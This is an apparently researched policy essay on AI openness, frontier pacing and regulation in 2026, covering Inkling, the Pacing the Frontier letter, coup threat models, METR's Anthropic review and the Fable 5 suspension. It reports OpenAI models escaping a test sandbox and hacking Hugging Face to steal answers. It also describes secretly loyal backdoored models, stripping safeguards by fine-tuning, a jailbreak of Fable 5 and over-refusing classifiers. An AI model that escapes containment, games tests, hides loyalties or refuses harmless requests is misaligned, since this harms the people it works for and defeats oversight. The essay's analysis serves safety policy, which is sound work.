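With Tinker, customers supply the examples, choose how to score the model's answers and control the training steps, while Thinking Machines runs the chips. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the tool became generally available in December 2025. It could save copies of a model during training, so customers didn't have to start again after an error, and they could send the model test prompts before training finished. They could also fine-tune other developers' models, including Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights.

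The computing needed for retraining is cheap. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives a training price of $1.50 per million tokens for a newer Thinking Machines model when the examples are fairly short. If each of the law firm's 6,000 corrections were 5,000 tokens long, training on all of them once would cost $45. Paying partners to check the corrections would cost far more.

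AI can now do some of the engineering as well. In one of the company's demonstrations, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a much smaller model, writing tests, preparing data, comparing training methods and fixing its own mistakes. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that this took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426. It cut the smaller model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which the original Inkling fine-tuned itself to write without the letter "e". A two-lawyer firm with no engineer could benefit from such help. But it's much harder to write a test for what a good chef knows than to have a computer check whether a text contains an "e".

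Inkling itself has 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion for each token. Thinking Machines says openly that it isn't the strongest model available and recommends it as a base for customisation. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares it with leading models of July 2026. The best results among those rivals were:

| Test | Inkling | Best open-weight rival | Best closed rival |
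|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Software tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM 5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 57.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 77.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 79.8% | 81.4% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

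Inkling was far behind in knowledge and programming but did well at following instructions, which is useful in a model that others will adapt. It is so large that most small firms would have to rent the chips to run it. The full version needs at least 2 terabytes of chip memory, which 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips would provide, and a compressed version needs eight of them.

The company's newer models are smaller and better. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model released on 30 July that performs about as well as Inkling with roughly a quarter of the weights. Inkling-Small scored 13 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, and Inkling 2 Small, released on 5 November, scored 31. Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November, and Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes it as small enough for a laptop.

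Renting can still be cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the Mini scores 20 on the index at $0.59 per task, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scores 28 at $0.15. A customer with ordinary needs would do better to rent Luna. The Mini would be worth choosing only if fine-tuning made up the difference on the customer's own work, or if the customer put a high value on privacy or on keeping the model. The law firm could compare the two models by running its private tests on both.

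A company that owns the weights is still subject to the developer's rules. Inkling's licence, Apache 2.0, is very permissive, but Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds restrictions that also cover modified versions. For instance, it forbids using the model for automated decisions that affect a person's rights in employment or healthcare. Thinking Machines can change the policy at any time, and the policy makes users responsible for whatever they build. Enforcement would be difficult. An independent operator's Hugging Face page, *Inkling*, offers a copy of the weights under the Apache licence with no added restrictions.

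### Decentralised alignment

Thinking Machines applies its argument about knowledge to values too. People's values differ as much as their know-how, but a handful of companies decide how AI behaves. Each company uses its last flagship model to produce training data for the next one and to judge its answers, so the new model inherits the old one's preferences, and every user gets the same model. Anyone who took over such a company would control the values of a model that millions of people use. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which the essay cites, warns that rulers and companies who no longer need people's work may stop caring about people.

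Under the company's alternative, *decentralised alignment*, many AI systems, trained in different places by the people who own them, would disagree, compete and learn from each other. The essay compares this to free speech and free markets, which let new ideas win support instead of averaging what people want today.

Thinking Machines wants these values in the weights because it thinks prompts change a model's behaviour only superficially. For example, nurses at a hospice might want a model to talk plainly about dying, although its developer trained it to steer such conversations towards a helpline. The nurses can ask for this in the prompt, but the model may drift back to its old habit. The developer could make the model obey prompts more completely, but that would give the same power to any attacker who could write to it. The hospice can instead change the habit by fine-tuning the model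 on a few hundred good conversations, which doesn't make it easier for outsiders to manipulate.

A developer's choices can greatly affect how a model handles dangerous and harmless requests. The Inkling model card gives results from FORTRESS, a test that includes both. Claude Fable 5 scored 96% on the dangerous requests and 55% on the harmless ones, while Inkling scored 78% and 96%. A bank might prefer Claude Fable 5's balance, and a toxicology laboratory might prefer Inkling's. Customers who rent a model mostly have to accept the provider's choice.

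The last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. The hospice's model would therefore start with habits from at least two companies. Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that open weights let people inspect and revise such choices. People can revise them, but inspecting them is harder. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and "almost nothing of interest" in the document about training data, so the hospice would have to find unwanted habits by testing.

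Retraining lets the hospice change a habit, but it also lets someone else remove a safeguard. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Updating less than 1% of the weights may be enough to remove a safeguard. The company accepts that refusals are not a lasting protection in an open-weight model, and it has three replies.

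Thinking Machines' first reply is that it tested the worst case. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. They did no better than other open-weight models that were already available, so the company judged that the release added little risk. This argument is reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, but it can't justify being the first to release a more dangerous one. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models improve.

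The second reply is to release models in stages. In the middle stage, customers can fine-tune a model through Tinker while Thinking Machines keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. The company says this preserves most of the benefits of openness. But customers don't own the model at this stage, and the essay recommends owning over renting. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a staged release. At launch, customers could fine-tune the model only through Tinker and could not download their fine-tuned versions. The company planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. The wait could be much longer for a more dangerous model, and Thinking Machines doesn't promise to release every model's weights.

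The third reply is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Early experiments suggest that removing documents about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from the training data makes a model worse at harmful tasks without affecting its other abilities. A model can't easily reveal what it never learned, even after someone removes its safeguards. Thinking Machines says it is an open question whether this approach works, since a capable enough model might work out the missing facts.

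None of these replies addresses the people who use a model that somebody else owns. Thinking Machines objects that a centrally made model carries its owner's values rather than its users', but the same would be true of the hospice's model. The hospice's patients may have no more say than they had under the original developer, though they can at least complain to the director.

### Whether people stay necessary

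The AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic objects that the essay assumes humans will stay necessary. This threatens the essay's first premise, that useful knowledge comes from people doing the work. If AI agents order a restaurant's ingredients, talk to its suppliers and watch which dishes customers leave unfinished, the agents will acquire the local knowledge. Hayek's argument for letting whoever is on the spot decide would apply to them as well as to people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe an economy in which AI makes every decision, with some decisions made by local AI systems. Learning could then be widely distributed among machines without involving people.

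Thinking Machines says that a machine should do what it can reliably do alone, and does not want to protect human tasks for their own sake. It regards human participation as a technical problem. People now communicate with AI through what it calls "a small text box and a long wait", which is too slow and narrow for much of what they know. The company is developing *interaction models*, which take in speech and images live and let people interrupt. It also objects to judging AI by the length of the tasks it can finish alone, and would rather measure what people and AI achieve together. Better tools of this kind would help people contribute whatever they know, but wouldn't ensure that people always know something the AI doesn't.

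Other writers give reasons to think the change will be slow or incomplete. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei expects machines to gain access to more private knowledge but doubts that they can win where people closely guard the knowledge that matters. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a talk, argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, tools like Tinker could be useful for many years. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect humans to keep a real advantage, but in rarer cases.

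Thinking Machines' better reply is that people should decide what is worth doing, whatever machines can do. This claim doesn't depend on people being more capable than machines, since a town might want a human judge even if an AI made fewer mistakes. But if nobody needs people's work, they can't insist on a say by threatening to stop. If a restaurant could run without its chef, the chef might keep control by owning it or because the law required a human in charge, but not just by having once trained its model.

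## Proposals to keep the most advanced AI in few hands

Thinking Machines wants organisations everywhere to train their own models. But in July 2026, less than three weeks after the company published its essay, its chief scientist, John Schulman, signed a statement warning that AI might soon improve itself faster than people can learn to control it. Wider training would not remove that danger. Some of the people most worried about it want a few closely watched developers to build the most advanced systems, while everyone else uses or adapts less powerful ones.

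### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and, as Willison (2026) noted, 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

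The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The best-known earlier letter, from 2023, called for a pause, but Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) points out that it came from outside the leading companies and that none of their key people took part.

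The signatories disagree about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

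A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

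The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that equally disobedient agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so he thought researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct this behaviour.

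### Why a few developers are easier to restrain

The letter's plan would be far easier to carry out with five developers than with two hundred, though the letter does not call for fewer. The plan is difficult because each developer would like the others to slow down while it carries on.

Suppose two labs agree to slow down for two years. Each gets 3 points a month while both keep the agreement, and 1 point a month if both race. A lab that races in secret gets 5, which is 2 more than it would get by keeping the agreement. If the other lab notices after three months and starts racing too, the cheating lab has gained 6 points but loses 42 over the remaining 21 months. If the other lab notices only after 18 months, the cheating lab gains 36 points and loses 12. With these numbers, a lab benefits from cheating if the other lab takes more than a year to notice.

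Quick detection requires inspectors who know what to look for, and few people have the skills. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Inspecting five developers that thoroughly would take one person about two and a half years, and inspecting two hundred would take more than a hundred years. The developers also have to trust one another, and the number of pairs of rivals rises from 10 with five developers to 19,900 with two hundred.

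If AI is building the next generation of AI, a secret lead of three months might be permanent, so the example is too optimistic in assuming that the honest lab can catch up once it notices the cheating. In that case, inspectors would have to be in place before anyone cheated. Amodei therefore begins his plan with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who have much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic has committed to this. His next steps, common limits among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, are much harder. Chinese critics call the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A slowdown that left out China would restrain only some of the important developers.

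### The unilateralist's curse

The problem remains even when everyone means well, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus, and each must decide whether to publish the discovery. All of them want to do good, but each misjudges the consequences a little. Only one of them has to publish to make it public, so the scientist who most overestimates the benefits in effect decides for everyone. The more scientists there are, the larger that overestimate is likely to be.

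The same reasoning applies to AI models. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of releasing a dangerous model because it wrongly thinks the model safe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, the chance is about 10% with five developers and about 98% with two hundred. This is probably the best short argument for concentration, because it holds even if no one is wicked or unusually careless.

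The result depends heavily on the developers' risks being independent. Developers read the same research, use similar safety tests and face the same commercial pressure, so they will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one year out of ten, every developer's tests miss some new danger, and each developer then has a 20% chance of a reckless release. In other years the chance is zero. Each developer's average risk is still 2% a year, but the chance that at least one of two hundred developers makes a reckless release is only 10% a year.

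| Assumption | Five developers | Two hundred developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 10% | 98% |
| Each has a 20% risk, but only in one year out of ten | 7% | 10% |
| All make the same decision, with a 2% risk | 2% | 2% |
| Five racing leaders at 10% each; two hundred smaller developers at 0.05% each | 41% | 10% |

The last row also drops the unstated assumption that a developer's risk doesn't depend on its size or its rivals. A model well behind the frontier usually adds little danger, as Thinking Machines argued about Inkling, while a handful of leaders racing for a huge prize may take more risks than any small company could. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the table can't show which future is safer, but it does show that what matters is how many developers can build something dangerous. That number is still small, but it grows as training gets cheaper,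 and it could jump if one leader released the weights of a dangerous model.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to each other, vote, or defer to what the group would decide. This is easier for five chief executives than for two hundred. They also describe the opposite problem, in which any member of a group can block something useful. If five governments all had to approve a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, about 41% of safe models would be rejected.

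### One joint project

A single project would do the most to end the race. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The consortium's member states would ban all other advanced AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

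Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought weighed the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), looking mainly at racing, security and power.

A joint project would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it might either ease or worsen the race with China. The companies could pool their chips, which might lengthen their lead. A longer lead could allow more caution, since a six-month pause would use up a two-month lead but not a two-year one. But China might respond with a crash programme of its own, and a large organisation without competitors might be slow.

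One project would have fewer sites to guard, and intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to help. But it would also be the world's most attractive target, and a single theft could expose all its work. Governments could help several companies protect their model weights without merging them, which weakens the security argument for a merger.

Hadshar and Davidson saw concentration of power as the greatest danger of a single project. When there are several companies, customers and employees can leave for a rival, and governments can buy from someone else. A single project would remove these checks, and a state that ran it would have much less reason to regulate it strictly. They found the overall balance very unclear but tentatively judged that one project would be worse. They recommended working to make either arrangement go well rather than trying to bring about a merger.

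The Hugging Face incident is another reason for caution, because the first people to notice what OpenAI's models were doing worked for a different company. A single project would have fewer skilled outsiders able to catch its mistakes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks at a possible compromise. Intelsat was the consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their stakes. The United States had a reason to begin because it started with more than half the votes, and other countries had a reason to join because it would lose that majority as their shares grew. This model is weaker for AI because satellites developed over decades, whereas whoever controlled a self-improving AI project for its first two years might never have to give up the majority.

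### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes what could go wrong. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and they can refuse to cooperate, as troops have when ordered to fire on crowds. Advanced AI could do these people's work, and the paper sets out three ways a small group could use this to take power.

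- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the president. No general would have to agree to an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. It might pass its tests, work in a defence ministry for years and act only when the moment came. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
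- **Exclusive access.** A company whose AI had begun to improve itself might, for some months, have the equivalent of thousands of first-rate strategists, hackers and weapons designers. Everyone else would still be using the previous generation.

Concentration makes all of these easier, especially exclusive access. If five developers each hold a fifth of the computing power, conspirators in one of them face rivals who together have four times as much. A single project would have no such rivals, and whoever controlled it would need to fool or remove only the people inside it. Having more developers gives more people the chance to try, but makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

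Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the strongest capabilities. They don't conclude that everyone should have the model weights. Their proposals would spread access and oversight, but a few institutions would still train the models.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei accepts much of this. He worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to governments or to companies, including his own. He would require autonomous weapons to respond to courts and lawmakers, and would give anyone facing government action the right to AI at least as capable as the government's in that case. That right would help a lot in fighting a tax demand or a deportation, but it would do little against a coup, because the coup's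 leaders would ignore the law.

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes a slower loss of power, in which nobody breaks the law. It starts from the *resource curse*, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because oil provides the state's income. A government that depends on its citizens' work has to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies would lose that incentive.

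Suppose a state gets $70 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. After automation, it gets $10 from those taxes and $60 from a few AI companies. A general strike could once have cut off most of the state's revenue, but now it could cut off only a tenth. A single AI company could cut off more than that by moving abroad.

Norway avoided the resource curse because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Drago and Laine want to avoid a similar curse with AI. They propose better technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that fear doesn't become a reason to centralise control. They also want to spread AI that makes people more useful and to strengthen democracy before the change comes.

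In their argument, automation weakens workers, and two hundred AI companies could automate people's jobs as thoroughly as three. The argument is therefore less directly against concentration than it first seems. More companies would mainly help the government, which could tax them without fearing that any one of them would leave.

### Who has to prove their case

Some who want many developers, such as Naam (2026) in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, put the burden of proof on those who want few. Naam contrasts a *singleton* world, in which the most trustworthy people build one perfect AI, with a *plural* world, in which almost everybody has access to powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have survived better and done more for people's freedom and well-being. He adds that some of the last century's worst catastrophes came from concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests on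 "thought experiments and hypotheticals".

The historical point about tyranny is strong. The other half of the comparison was already out of date when he published it on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and attacked another company. One incident with little damage doesn't show that AI could take over the world, but it was a real event rather than a thought experiment. It doesn't clearly favour concentration either, because one of the few leading developers caused it.

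Naam's examples of past technologies also leave out those that don't fit the argument. The printing press and the mobile phone did more good than harm, and no single user of either could kill a million people. But governments have tried for decades to keep nuclear weapons in few hands, and by international agreement only two laboratories hold the smallpox virus. A reader, Rod Deyo, made a similar objection in a comment under the essay, asking people to imagine a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The dispute is over whether AI is more like the phone or the virus, and history can't settle that in advance.

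Few people in this debate propose a singleton. Amodei wants several companies under supervision, and people from rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Naam's rule is harder to apply to their more modest plans.

It would be fairer to ask for the most evidence from whoever proposes an irreversible step. That would count heavily against handing the world to a single AI, as Naam says, and equally against publishing the weights of a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus, because nobody can recall the copies. A two-year limit on who may train such models would need less evidence, provided it ended on time. Governments often find reasons to keep emergency powers, so the law should make the limit expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

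### What Anthropic let METR publish

If only a few developers build the most advanced AI, outsiders have to know what those developers are doing. METR's work at Anthropic is among the most thorough attempts so far to find out. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

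On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarized by Bot Mutiny). METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main evidence was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

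Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information and allowed METR to say that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

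A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would show every rival how to do the same, so a company that wants the whole industry to slow down has a respectable reason to redact the details. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

A second document shows why the access mattered. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It would have been more accurate to tell the public that the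 factor was about two than that it was less than two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

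Anthropic deserves some credit for letting in people who then criticised it publicly, but it could have refused. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted evidence could judge whether the redactions were necessary without passing the secrets to competitors. Distributed development doesn't automatically solve this problem, because a developer can release a model's weights and still reveal little about its training, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

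### The regulators that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman want

The heads of three leading developers all called for some form of public control in the summer of 2026. Amodei's June proposal is the most detailed. He would treat advanced AI models like aircraft, with a regulator on the pattern of the US Federal Aviation Administration:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.
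- The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those four risks, and with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Companies would have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents.
- Either a public agency or private organisations under government inspection could do the testing.

Amodei also wants democracies to share chips, deny them to adversaries and adopt common safety rules. Other countries could join if they met the group's standards. The plan would spread some learning capacity among allies while keeping it from others.

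Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an international body in July. According to Huxiu, the United States would lead it, and it could slow the whole industry if necessary. Unlike an American agency, such a body could deal with a race that crosses borders. But other countries would have to accept American leadership, and the United States would have to accept decisions that went against American companies.

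Altman has been less specific. OpenAI said in July that the world might one day have to control the speed of AI development, and that it wanted to work on the tools for this with other labs and the open-source community, in an effort led by the US government. In August Altman warned of the opposite danger, that a few companies or people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thought fear of AI escaping human control could contribute to this, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

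Wheatley takes this as a thinly veiled criticism of Amodei. The warning is sound whoever its target was, but OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed and is one of the few companies that Altman's listeners might worry about. Altman and Amodei may agree more than the exchange suggests, since both their companies endorsed the July letter and Amodei has warned about companies seizing power.

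### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 the proposals had become draft laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
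|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block them | The government must approve each advanced model | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
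| Control over speed | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into them | None | None |

The MONITOR Act would in effect give the government's current practice a legal basis. Officials already decide which frontier models companies may release, and in June they had Anthropic suspend two models, but Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency. A company that objects to a decision is better protected when a statute states the grounds for it than when officials rely on their own judgment.

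The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the July signatories asked for. Hashim and colleagues point out that the regulator could demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. If this had been law in July, Hugging Face would have had a clear claim against OpenAI.

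The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, a developer like Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it once would have made in three years. The bill is also still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter.

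Until Congress acts, the main national commitments are voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason not to upset it, which is why METR's refusal of payment was valuable.

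### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

Many of the people calling for these rules run or work for the companies the rules would cover. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that government-backed pacing could make a small circle of companies indispensable, because they would define the dangers and write the rules. He sees the same future behind a rival industry letter supporting open-weight models, with AI embedded everywhere and a few firms controlling its foundations. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed it because he thought preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger.

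Rules can protect large firms. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $10 million per model. A developer that spends $2 billion on a model pays an extra 0.5%, while one that spends $40 million pays an extra 25%. This is why most of the proposals exempt small developers or require less of them. Amodei's tests would apply only above a threshold of compute, and the original FRONTIER Act based a developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A hospital that fine-tunes a modest open-weight model would probably be exempt. The rules would burden a company trying to join the leaders, just when it became a serious competitor.

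Large companies can also gain from rules that are too weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than under current law. He suspected that commercial interests had won. A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation similar to the SAFE AI Act, with embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of self-improvement. Lawmakers can use the company's expertise, but should compare its draft with its essays.

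Whether speed limits favour the leaders depends on how the regulator designs them. Suppose the leading developer scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 50. If both are limited to 20% growth a year and grow at that rate, after three years they score 173 and 86, and the follower is still at half the leader's level. If only the leader is limited, and the follower grows by 60% a year, the follower reaches 205 in that time and overtakes the leader.

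A limit on the frontier alone would therefore weaken incumbents, contrary to what Scott and others fear. It would also let more companies catch up. Each of them could release something dangerous, so the regulator would have to extend the limit to them too.

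## The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government, without waiting for Congress, used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two frontier models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide. The public had never had access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has vetted.

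### A head start for defenders

Anthropic restricts these models because they are unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that attackers can use, for example, to read a hospital's patient records. The same skill helps people repair flaws or exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave the first of the models, Mythos Preview, only to twelve large American technology and financial companies and about 40 other organisations, through Project Glasswing. They could then repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

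A head start helps defenders only if they finish fixing flaws before attackers catch up. Somebody has to find the flaw and write a repair, called a *patch*, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Suppose that for a program that stores hospital scans, finding the flaw takes two weeks, writing the patch takes another two weeks, and installing it everywhere takes two months. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, the flaw will already be fixed. But a hospital that updates its software once a year will still be exposed. It may even be worse off, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

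There is good evidence that defenders used the time to find flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

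There is less evidence that the software people use became safer. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and the count probably misses some repairs. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. All these figures come from Anthropic, and they measure flaws found and repaired rather than attacks prevented.

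The programme also left Anthropic to choose who got protection first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including some in healthcare, power and water. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, and expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. OpenAI presented the first, GPT-5.6 Sol, within a month. It did about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws.

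### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help a cyberattack. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too. It still said at the launch that probably no model could resist every *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.

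Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

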